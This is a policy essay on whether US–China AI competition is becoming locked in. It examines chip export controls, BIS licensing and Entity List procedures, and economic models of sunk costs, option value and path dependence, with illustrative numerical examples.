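# Lock-in and Reversibility in US–China AI Competition

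## The rivalry over AI and what it means for it to be locked in

The United States and China have the world's two most advanced artificial intelligence industries, and each government treats the other as its main competitor in the field. They compete through subsidies, state plans and alliances, and most visibly through American rules on who may buy the chips that AI needs.

Lock-in is a state in which a policy persists because leaving it has become difficult, whether or not it is still the best choice. Suppose evidence mounted that the US and China would both do better by cooperating, say because advanced AI endangered both of them more than either endangers the other. Either government might still find it hard to change course, because firms would have built factories that are profitable only while the rivalry lasts, and the other side might no longer want the goods it had lost access to.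 A long-lasting policy is not necessarily locked in. A government may keep a rule for ten years because its officials still think, on good evidence, that the rule is right.

Two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, writing for the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, trace the change in US policy toward China through successive national security strategies. The 2010 strategy called for deeper cooperation with China. The 2017 strategy named China a "strategic competitor", and by 2022 the US government considered China the only rival with both the will and the power to remake the international order. AI is central to the contest, the students explain, because people who favour separating the two countries' technology expect it to win wars, let the leading country dominate the world economy, and give that country control of technical standards. The students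 doubt all three claims. They argue that battlefields are less predictable than markets, that growth depends more on how well businesses use a technology than on who leads in it, and that language models do not need the universal compatibility that once made the dominant PC design so powerful.

They wrote in 2025, and the debate has since shifted to a question their objections address less well. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, focuses on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If the first country to fully automate that work gains a decisive lead, an advantage of a few months is worth a great deal of money and diplomatic trouble. If the effects arrive gradually, it is worth much less. Nobody has settled which is true, and most disagreements about policy towards China come back to that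 question.

### Why chips are the point of pressure

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers train a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the numbers to improve its output. They use the trained model by running new data through it. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplication and addition. AI chips do thousands of these calculations at once, with fast memory beside the processor to supply the data. Developers link tens of thousands of these chips together in data centres, and the resulting processing power is usually called compute.

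Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC's equipment includes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch firm with no competitor in that technology. Designers lay out the circuits with software from Cadence and Synopsys, both American. The fast memory these chips use comes mainly from South Korea.

Chips are easier to withhold than the other ingredients of AI. Researchers publish their methods and anyone can download an open model, but advanced chips have to pass through a handful of firms, nearly all of them in the United States or in places friendly to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces most American export controls, has also tried to control models. In January 2025 it created an export category for model weights, the numbers that make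 up a trained model. It deleted the category in November 2026 while extending its controls on chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

How much difference can withheld chips make? Rhodium Group compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Strict and well-enforced controls would raise the American advantage in 2027 from about 6 times to 12 times. The picture for 2030 depends on how fast China expands its own chip production:

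| American policy | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US advantage in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese firms may rent compute from US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter: controls tightened and enforced | 17 times | 5 times |

The choice of policy more than triples the advantage if Chinese chipmaking disappoints, but raises it by only two-thirds if Chinese chipmaking succeeds. Although these scenarios are sensitive to their assumptions, they fit Wessner's judgement in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

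### How an export control works

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods, software or services abroad, or require a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular sale or set of sales. BIS also announces how it will judge licence applications, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It can therefore loosen or tighten a control considerably without changing the list of controlled goods.

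Some controls apply to the product itself. For chips, BIS uses total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. In 2022 BIS set the threshold at 4,800, but the control covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and stayed legal to export. In October 2023 BIS dropped the speed condition, which brought both chips under the control. Much of the later expansion of the rules has also been in response to workarounds.

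Other controls depend on who the buyer is. BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send US technology without a licence. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added to the list Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian organisations. Others depend on what the buyer does with the chips, such as the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

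Without the foreign direct product rule, American law would have little control over chips made in Taiwan. Under this rule, a good made entirely abroad still needs a US licence if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment. So when a Chinese company sends a powerful chip design to a factory in Taiwan, the factory needs Washington's permission to deliver the chips, even though no part of the transaction takes place in the United States. The version of the rule for advanced computing applies wherever the chips are going.

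### From 2018 to December 2026

- August 2018: Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, the statute on which BIS's controls now rest.
- May 2019: The Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List. In 2020 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from chips made abroad.
- October 2022: BIS required licences for selling China the leading AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips.
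- October 2023: BIS extended the rules to the A800 and H800.
- December 2024: BIS added the fast memory that AI chips use.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a system of chip licences covering the whole world in tiers. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
- October 2025: After months of tariffs and of Chinese limits on rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce at a meeting in South Korea.
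- December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a strong chip one generation behind its best.
- May and September 2026: Trump and Xi met in Beijing and Washington. They agreed on an AI dialogue and extended the truce to 10 January 2027.
- November 2026: BIS issued the rule on overseas data centres and formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

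Morrison Foerster describes the path since 2022 as uneven but clearly towards more control. The exceptions include the 2025 truce, much of which consists of postponements. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that the United States put off until 10 November 2026 a rule extending its restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) claimed that China had committed to "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths, but *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina forum, describes the same step as a suspension until November 2026. A government can bring back a suspended rule by letting the date pass, so the truce is easier to end than to turn into a settlement.

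### Posture, pathways and signposts

A competitive posture is the set of laws, spending, alliances and stated aims by which a country treats another as a rival to outpace in AI. Changing one control does not necessarily change the posture. When Trump opened the way for H200 sales to China, the United States still withheld its best chips, and its stated aim was still to stay ahead. China's posture centers on self-reliance, its policy of replacing foreign technology, especially chips and chipmaking tools, with Chinese products.

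Pathways are the sequences of policies that a government can still follow from where it stands, and another government's choices can close them. Some American officials and businesspeople, the best known of whom is Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, have long wanted to sell China good but not the best chips, so that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology and the United States would keep leverage over them. The American government can keep offering the chips, but the policy will achieve little if Chinese firms do not buy them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200.

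A signpost is an observable development chosen in advance as a reason to reconsider a strategy. An administration that withholds chips to preserve a lead might decide today that it will review the policy if Chinese factories come to supply most of the AI chips sold in China, or if an AI system causes a serious accident across borders. Choosing early matters because officials can later read almost any development as support for what they are already doing. Rhodium Group sees this in Beijing and among both American hawks and doves, all of whom commit further to measures that fit their view of the world and discount the costs.

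### What cooperation could mean

"Cooperation" covers at least five different things, and they ask very different amounts of the two governments.

The least demanding arrangement is a channel for one government to warn the other that an AI system has done something dangerous. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set one up, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It needs staff, a secure line and regular use. It is well short of a treaty, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

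Limits on military use go further, because they restrict what a country may do with its own weapons. In 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was a mutual declaration, not a formal agreement. The 2026 understanding covers major military action in general. Neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

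Shared safety testing would mean exchanging methods for testing whether a model is dangerous and for making it safer. Brookings proposes a standing dialogue for this, separate from any negotiation. Bessent has said that the two countries expect to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing is difficult because a good test for an ability such as hacking reveals something to the other side about how to build it.

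A verified pause in development is the most demanding option. Both countries would stop or slow the training of more capable models, and each would need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement. The two governments have announced no such agreement. Some of the Americans who most want to slow down are also among the firmest supporters of chip controls. Rhodium Group says that the AI company Anthropic and many hawks believe the United States can pace itself only if something also slows China, and chip controls are their way of slowing China without an agreement.

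Relaxed trade in chips is the fifth, and the only one that requires the United States to loosen its controls.

A government can lose one of these options and keep the others. The two countries could maintain an incident line even under the strictest chip controls. They might be unable to verify a pause even with free trade in chips, if neither would admit inspectors to its data centres. Chip trade could stay closed permanently because China no longer wants the chips, while testers from both countries meet every few months.

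Safety diplomacy and the technology contest moved in different directions in November 2026. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes no such agreement, but it reports Xi urging the two countries to guard together against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. BIS's rule on overseas data centres took effect the same day, and the additions to the Entity List followed on 23 November. Bessent saw no conflict, saying that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He may be right that the two governments can run safety talks and a technology contest side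 by side for as long as they like. A more worrying possibility is that they agree on safety where they give up little by doing so, while the contest has become hard for either to leave.

### Three tests of reversibility

To tell these possibilities apart, it helps to put the same questions to each part of the posture.

One test of reversibility is whether a rule can be formally repealed or loosened. An agency can rewrite its own regulation, but only Congress can repeal a statute. The AI Diffusion Rule passes this test, though the process was slow. The government stopped enforcing the rule within four months but took another eighteen to withdraw it formally. Morrison Foerster reports that it was unclear in the meantime which parts still applied.

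Reversal in effect is a return of trade, trust or behaviour to roughly what it was before the rule, and it can fail even when the formal steps to undo the rule are complete. The H200 chip is the clearest case so far. The Commerce Department reportedly issued licences, but no chips had reportedly reached China when CSIS, a Washington think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, because the Chinese Communist Party had restricted purchases. CSIS relies on press reports here, but Bessent's remark about orders supports the same account.

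One test of lock-in is whether those who gain from a rule have enough power to block its repeal. The AI Diffusion Rule had strong opponents in the chip industry and among allied governments, and few supporters with money at stake. By contrast, American officials and lawmakers have built careers on the controls on China. Chinese chip designers also benefit, because they gain customers whenever Nvidia cannot sell, and they have good reason to want Beijing's restrictions on purchases to stay in place after Washington's have gone. This test is the hardest to apply because opposition to a repeal often stays hidden until someone proposes one, so the best evidence comes from past attempts at repeal.

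## The logic of policies that become costly to undo

A government can get stuck with a policy even when nobody is blocking its repeal and nobody made a foolish decision. Economists explained how this happens by studying firms that enter a market and are slow to leave.

### Sunk costs and hysteresis

In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Avinash Dixit modelled a firm that must pay a lump sum to start making a product. The sum is sunk, so the firm does not get it back if it closes. Once open, the firm has constant running costs and sells at a price that moves unpredictably. It can close whenever it likes, but it must pay the lump sum again to reopen.

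Suppose the firm makes one unit a year, with running costs of $1, and pays $4 to enter. At an interest rate of 2.5%, tying up the $4 costs it 10 cents a year. If today's price were certain to last, the firm should enter when the price is above $1.10 and leave when it is below $1.00. Now suppose the price moves by roughly 10% in a typical year. In Dixit's model, the firm should wait to enter until the price reaches about $1.47. After entering, it should stay until the price falls to about 77 cents.

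At a price of 90 cents the firm loses 10 cents a year, but it may still be right to stay open, because if it closed and the price recovered, it would have to spend another $4 to reopen. The same reasoning makes a firm outside the market slow to enter, since the price might collapse just after it spends $4 it can't recover.

When the price is between 77 cents and $1.47, whether the firm is open depends on past prices. A firm that entered during a brief spell at $1.50 will still be operating when the price is back at $1.00, while an identical firm that was not exposed to the higher price will not have entered. Economists call this hysteresis, the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone.

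For a government, the "price" is the advantage of competing over cooperating, and the lump sum is what it spends on new agencies, subsidies and bargains with allies. A government that dismantles its controls may have to persuade its allies and train its officials again if relations turn bad, so it has a reason to keep the controls even when they do slight harm. It will need much stronger evidence for cooperation to drop the controls than it would have needed to decide against them in the first place.

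Dixit's firm maximises its expected profit throughout, so the fact that it would not enter the market today is no reason for it to leave. Similarly, showing that neither the US nor China would choose the AI rivalry afresh is not enough to show that either should abandon it.

However, the result depends on the type of investment. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studied a firm that pays for a research project with an unpredictable outcome. Such a firm can abandon research quickly, at a price above the ordinary break-even point and sometimes while still expecting a profit. An AI rivalry involves both factories and research, and the research may be easier to stop.

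### The value of an open choice

Dixit's firm can always return by paying again, but some choices are final. Economists who worked on the natural environment asked how a government should treat such choices. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that someone could develop now or preserve for the time being. Development is permanent, and the value of the wild land is uncertain now but will be better known later. The usual method was to replace the uncertain benefits with their average and compare the totals. Arrow and Fisher showed that this overstates the case for developing, because a developer also gives up the chance to act on what people learn. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion with the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The conclusion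 does not depend on risk aversion.

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a government can adopt either a rigid competitive posture that earns 10 now or a flexible one that earns 8. The rigid posture may earn more because firms and allies invest more readily in a policy they expect to last. Later, there is a 0.4 probability that cooperation is worth 30 and competition 10. Otherwise, competition is worth 20 and cooperation nothing. A government with a rigid posture has to compete in either case.

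| Posture | Now | Later, if cooperation is better (0.4) | Later, if competition is better (0.6) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 10 | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| Flexible, and the government learns which case it is in | 8 | 30 | 20 | 32 |
| Flexible, but the government never learns | 8 | 10 | 20 | 24 |

A flexible government that never learns has to guess. Competing would earn it 16 on average and cooperating 12, so it competes. It gave up 2 at the start to keep a choice it never uses. Learning would raise its payoff from 24 to 32, so learning is worth 8.

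Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave "option value" a second meaning in their work on business investment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) and *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) both examine how the two meanings are related. The first measure, 8, is the value of learning to a government that has already stayed flexible. The second is the flexible total minus the best a government could do if it had to settle everything today. The best it could do is the rigid posture's 26, so the second measure is 6.

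If *p* is the probability that cooperation is better, the rigid total is 30 − 10*p* and the flexible total is 28 + 10*p*, so the flexible total is higher whenever *p* exceeds 0.1. A government could be almost 90 percent sure that competing is right and still do better by keeping its choice open. If it will never learn whether cooperation is better, flexibility is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 0.55.

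So the result depends mainly on whether the government learns in time and then acts on what it learns. If the chance of its doing both is *q*, the flexible total becomes 24 + 8*q*, which exceeds 26 only if *q* is above one quarter. A government with good intelligence and the freedom to change policy should meet that threshold easily. Meeting it is harder if the evidence is ambiguous or if a legislature would refuse to change course.

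In these figures, the rigid posture is also completely irreversible, which few policies are. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online forum post, describes reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects would fade on their own and how far people could deliberately undo them. If the government could leave the rigid posture at a loss of 5, the two postures would be equally good. If the loss were smaller, the rigid one would be better because of its extra 2 at the start.

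Arrow and Fisher also assume that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. This fits some questions about AI, such as how quickly Chinese factories improve, but fits others badly. A government can hardly find out whether its rival would answer an incident line until the line exists, so waiting to set one up teaches it little.

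The result also does not extend automatically from all-or-nothing choices to choices of degree, such as how strict to make a control. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the preference for flexibility holds widely, including whenever information is worth more to a more flexible decision-maker. It can fail when the decision-maker strongly dislikes uneven results over time.

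People can also disagree about which choice is irreversible. A supporter of export controls can point out that a chip delivered to a Chinese data centre cannot be taken back, whereas a chip withheld this year can be sold next year. On this view, withholding is the flexible policy, and Arrow and Fisher's argument favours it. This reasoning holds only if the buyer will still want the chip next year. If the buyer spends the year building a replacement, withholding is irreversible too.

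### Increasing returns in politics

The discussion so far has assumed that the cost of changing course is the same whenever the government does it. In politics that cost tends to rise with time, and *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) gives the standard explanation. A process has increasing returns if each step makes another step in the same direction more likely, because the benefits of staying on the path grow relative to those of the alternatives.

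Pierson uses the example of an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from a half to two-thirds. If the urn held 500 balls of each colour, drawing a red one would raise the chance by only 0.05 percentage points. The mixture therefore stabilises, at proportions that depend largely on luck in the first few draws. The urn can settle on any mixture, but Pierson thinks many social processes have only two stable outcomes.

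The economist Brian Arthur identified conditions under which a technology behaves like this, and Pierson, building on work by the economic historian Douglass North, finds all of them in politics. Setting up an organisation is expensive, so people have a reason to keep using it. People get better at what they do repeatedly. A choice is often more useful when others have made the same one, and people try to back the option they expect to win, which helps it to win. In a technological rivalry, officials would learn to write tighter controls while nobody got practice at cooperating. Allies would bring their own rules into line, and investors would commit money on the expectation that the rivalry will continue.

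Pierson gives several reasons why the effect is stronger in politics than in markets. A worker with a bad boss can look for another job, but a law binds even the people who dislike it. Those who hold authority can use it to change the rules and gain more authority. A firm with a bad product sees its sales fall, but a government may never find out whether a policy worked, and people who cannot tell usually fit new information to what they already believe.

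A politician who ends a rivalry bears the burden of switching at once, while most of the benefit goes to successors. In 1981, for example, an adviser asked David Stockman, President Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the American state pension. Stockman reportedly declined to spend political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Politicians also write rules to be hard for their opponents to undo, even if this limits their own options too.

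The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that path dependence matters less than it seems. They argue that it is unreasonable to call an outcome inefficient if nobody could have known better at the time, and that if somebody could have, an investor would have made money by backing the better path. Pierson answers that the second point hardly applies to political institutions, because someone who designs a better one cannot patent it or raise venture capital for it. This answer is convincing for a rivalry between states, because nobody can make a profit by buying up the rivalry and ending it. The first point is harder to dismiss. Pierson accepts that for making policy, as opposed to explaining history, the sensible question is whether anyone can now change the path.

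*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to decide the outcome. Two countries might get better at both competing and cooperating with practice, but if cooperation improved much faster, they could end up cooperating regardless of how they began. So a growing bureaucracy or chip industry is weak evidence of lock-in by itself. Lock-in depends on whether the alternative is getting worse by comparison.

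In Pierson's account, a locked-in path still changes within limits, and it can end when something erodes or overwhelms whatever sustains it. Governments can sometimes order everyone to switch paths together, as Britain did in moving to the metric system, but that was mainly a coordination problem, and switching costs were low. Switching is harder in a rivalry because each government can give orders only to its own side.

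### Pathways and how they close

If the cost of switching rises every year, a government needs to know what its alternatives are and when they will run out. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method from water engineering for planning this under deep uncertainty. It tests the method on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, where nobody knows how far the sea will rise or how much fresh water farmers will need.

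The planners begin by defining success, for instance no floods and no more than one water shortage in ten years. They then estimate when each policy will stop meeting that standard. They call this point an adaptation tipping point and its date the policy's sell-by date. The date varies by scenario and need only be roughly right. The planners draw the policies as lines on something like a metro map. Each line ends at its tipping point, and transfer stations mark where the government can switch policies. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of each whole route, including any switches between policies.

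To decide when to switch policies, planners choose signposts and give each one a trigger, the value at which they will act. Few policies can start the day the old one fails, so the trigger must leave enough lead time. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, a later version of the method (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019), adds opportunity tipping points, at which an action becomes possible or attractive.

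The most useful part of the Dutch case is how it keeps open an option the government would not need for decades. The IJsselmeer, a large lake, stores fresh water for dry summers. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the existing policy would last about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about ten. The government might eventually need to raise the water level substantially, though not before 2080. To preserve that expensive option, the study suggests low-cost planning rules in the meantime, such as allowing only adaptable buildings outside the dikes.

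Without such a rule, the chance to switch from competing to cooperating can disappear long before anyone needs it. Suppose that a government would gain 1 a year for five years after switching to cooperation, and that switching costs 2 plus 1 for each year it has already competed.

| Years already spent competing | Gain from cooperating | Cost of switching | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
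| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | −1 |

Switching is worthwhile only before year 3, when the government would break even. A signpost in year 4 would come too late to justify switching, even if it accurately showed that cooperation is worth 1 a year. If the switch takes a year to negotiate, the signpost has to appear before year 2.

These dates are sensitive to the assumptions. If the five good years start today, whether or not the government has switched, each year of delay also loses it a year of benefit, and the path closes after 18 months. If the signpost shows that cooperation is worth 2 a year, the path stays open until year 8. Most importantly, the result holds only if the switching cost keeps rising, which it might not, because factories wear out and firms that depended on a policy can find other business.

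A government can also deliberately keep the cost of switching low. If switching always cost 2, a government that saw the signpost in year 4 would still gain 3 by acting on it. Since the signpost has a 40% chance of appearing then, measures that kept the cost at 2 would be worth up to 1.2. Such measures could include putting expiry dates in the rules or having a few officials keep talking to the other side.

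### The case for a rigid posture

Methods from land use and water management may not carry over to a contest between states, mainly because a rival government's behaviour depends on what it thinks its opponent will do, whereas the sea level does not depend on what Dutch planners intend.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this will expect it to fight if attacked. Beijing can wait if it expects Washington to eventually lift its technology controls, but if it believes they are permanent, it may decide that competing is not worthwhile or offer more in a negotiation.

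In the option-value example, the rigid posture is worth 6 less than the flexible one, so to be the better choice its effect on the rival would have to be worth more than 6. If rigidity had a one in five chance of persuading the rival to give up the race, the rival's surrender would have to be worth more than 30, the value of the best outcome in the example. Someone who thinks that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world economy might accept that figure, but someone who expects the benefits of AI to spread gradually would probably find it too high.

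Schelling's argument also supports rigidity less than it first appears to, because a threat works only if the other side believes that it will suffer if it goes ahead and be spared if it stops. If a government cannot leave a competitive posture whatever its rival does, the rival gains nothing by holding back and may as well race. A commitment that deters is closer to a promise to keep the controls until a stated condition is met and then lift them, and a government that can no longer lift them cannot make that promise. Both governments could also commit themselves at the same time, in which case neither could back out and neither would have deterred the other.

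Limiting one's own freedom to change course can also help cooperation. Pierson gives the example of a monarch who accepts parliamentary control over taxes. Subjects who no longer fear for their wealth invest more, and the country grows faster. Similarly, a government that can abandon any agreement overnight will find it hard to persuade a rival to sign one. Flexibility in both directions therefore has a drawback that the option-value example leaves out. But Pierson notes that the successful cases mostly involve matters such as budget deficits and monetary policy, where everyone can see whether the government has kept its word. The abilities of an unreleased AI model are much harder to observe.

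A second argument for committing early does not depend on the rival's beliefs. Waiting means giving something up, and the loss may be large if a lead is valuable only briefly. In the example, the flexible government gives up 2 at the start. With a 0.4 chance that cooperation is better, flexibility is still worthwhile as long as this initial loss is below 8. The loss could easily exceed 8 if competing hard in the next year would decide who first automates AI research, and if that mattered as much as some people in both capitals believe.

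In a faster race, a government can also learn less before it has to choose. Staying flexible helps little if the evidence arrives after the race is over. The threshold of 0.55 then applies again, and the government should commit to competing unless it already thinks cooperation is more likely than not to be the better course. By this reasoning, someone who expects a short race and thinks advanced AI is probably a danger to both countries should want to cooperate immediately.

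## How laws and agencies make controls hard to remove

In the United States, undoing an export control can take a few weeks or several decades, depending mostly on whether an agency or Congress made it. Most of the controls on AI chips are rules that the president's officials wrote and can rewrite. Congress spent much of 2026 trying to change that.

### How BIS makes a control and grants a licence

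BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The previous statute lapsed in 2001, and for the next 17 years presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it annually. The 2018 act has no expiry date. Presidents had always renewed the emergency, so this changed little in practice, but the controls no longer need annual renewal to continue.

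Congress also freed BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that makes agencies consult the public before issuing a rule and lets people challenge rules in court. BIS can therefore write or remove a control quickly. The 2018 act lets the executive make most decisions about what to control, so a president could lift the 2022 chip controls without a vote in Congress.

A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case can go to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a group of senior officials from the same departments, then to a board of department heads, and finally to the president. The whole process should take at most 90 days, but it can take much longer. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications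 were stuck in what one official described as the longest backlog in more than 30 years. Exporters can't sell the chips while they wait, so a backlog at BIS restricts trade even if nobody decided to restrict it.

BIS also sets the standard for judging applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a sale unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review they weigh each sale on its merits. In January 2026, BIS moved the H200 and a comparable AMD chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, according to Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. BIS made this change with a single rule and could reverse it with another.

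### One vote can keep a firm on the Entity List

Removing a company from the Entity List is harder than adding one. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry. When all five departments take part, three votes are enough to add a company, and any one department can block its removal.

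Suppose each of the five departments has an 80% chance of favouring a proposal and decides independently. A proposal to add a firm would then pass 94% of the time, and a proposal to remove one only 33% of the time. Real departments talk to each other, so their votes tend to line up and the gap is smaller, but additions are always more likely to pass than removals.

Controls are also easier to restore than to lift under BIS's scheme for "validated end-users", foreign companies that may receive specified goods without a separate licence for each sale. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant that status but only a majority to withdraw it.

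One reasonable defence of this design is that the committee can correct a wrong listing later, but cannot take back equipment that a wrongly removed firm has bought. As with withheld chips, this defence weakens if a wrongly listed firm learns to do without American suppliers while it waits to be removed.

A department that blocks a removal can be overruled if any other department appeals. Appeals go first to the Advisory Committee, then to the board of department heads, and finally to the president. The committee and the board each decide by majority vote. A department might appeal over Huawei, but is much less likely to do so over the hundreds of obscure firms on the list.

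BIS (2008) stated explicitly in a rule that listed parties have a right to request removal, and the committee has granted such requests. If the committee refuses, the firm cannot appeal within the agency. The committee must also regularly review whether the original grounds for each listing still apply, but any resulting removal still requires a unanimous vote.

The voting rule also does not guarantee that a firm will be added quickly. The regulation requires a vote within 30 days after the chair, a Commerce official, circulates a proposal, but it sets no deadline for circulating one. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce stalled the listing of Megaspeed for months while Treasury Secretary Bessent and others pressed for it. It is unclear whether the chair did so by holding back a proposal, but the episode suggests that an unwilling Commerce Department can slow new restrictions as well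 as removals.

### Does the agency's growth drive the controls?

People who study bureaucracies often suspect agencies of expanding their missions to win bigger budgets. BIS may fit this pattern, because its budget has been rising quickly and its leaders want it to rise faster.

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). BIS (2025) requested $303 million and 830 positions for fiscal 2026. Congress added only $44 million, less than 40% of the increase BIS wanted, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter chip controls. Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports that the administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, nearly double the $235 million Congress enacted for 2026. The request covers 1,077 positions,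 according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

Most of the new staff would enforce existing rules. The budget would raise the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. Jeffrey Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that his investigators had more cases than they could handle. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that fines would cover the cost of the new agents (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). If Congress accepts that reasoning, BIS will be able to argue for keeping the controls on financial grounds, whether or not they work.

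So far, though, BIS's growth looks more like a result of the controls than a cause. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. About 60% of the extra money came in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS used it mainly to enforce controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and to set up an office for the security of information technology supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, which would be unusual for an agency trying to expand.

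Recent behaviour fits the theory even less well. The largest new control of 2026 was the November rule on overseas data centres, which BIS (2026) announced as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. An agency trying to enlarge its territory would be unlikely to announce that others had written its most important rule. Together with the delay over Megaspeed, this suggests that the pressure for tighter controls came from elsewhere in the government.

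Another explanation is that officials became more afraid of China. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kot (2025) argues that since the 1990s the United States had approved sales of technology for civilian use in China and refused sales that would directly help the Chinese military. As the Chinese state drew private firms and the military closer together, American officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian from military uses, and they moved from targeting particular users to restricting the whole country. Kot concedes that one case cannot establish the theory.

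If Kot is right, the controls persist because officials still believe in them, which is not lock-in. They would be easier to remove if China's military and civilian sectors were easier to tell apart. But China would have to reorganise part of its economy and then convince a suspicious United States that it had done so, which could take longer than repealing a law.

A larger BIS may still help sustain the controls later, even though the agency did little to start them. If hundreds of new investigators join and build careers on chip smuggling cases, they will know a great deal about evasion and have good reason to tell Congress about new loopholes.

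### The November 2026 rule on remote access

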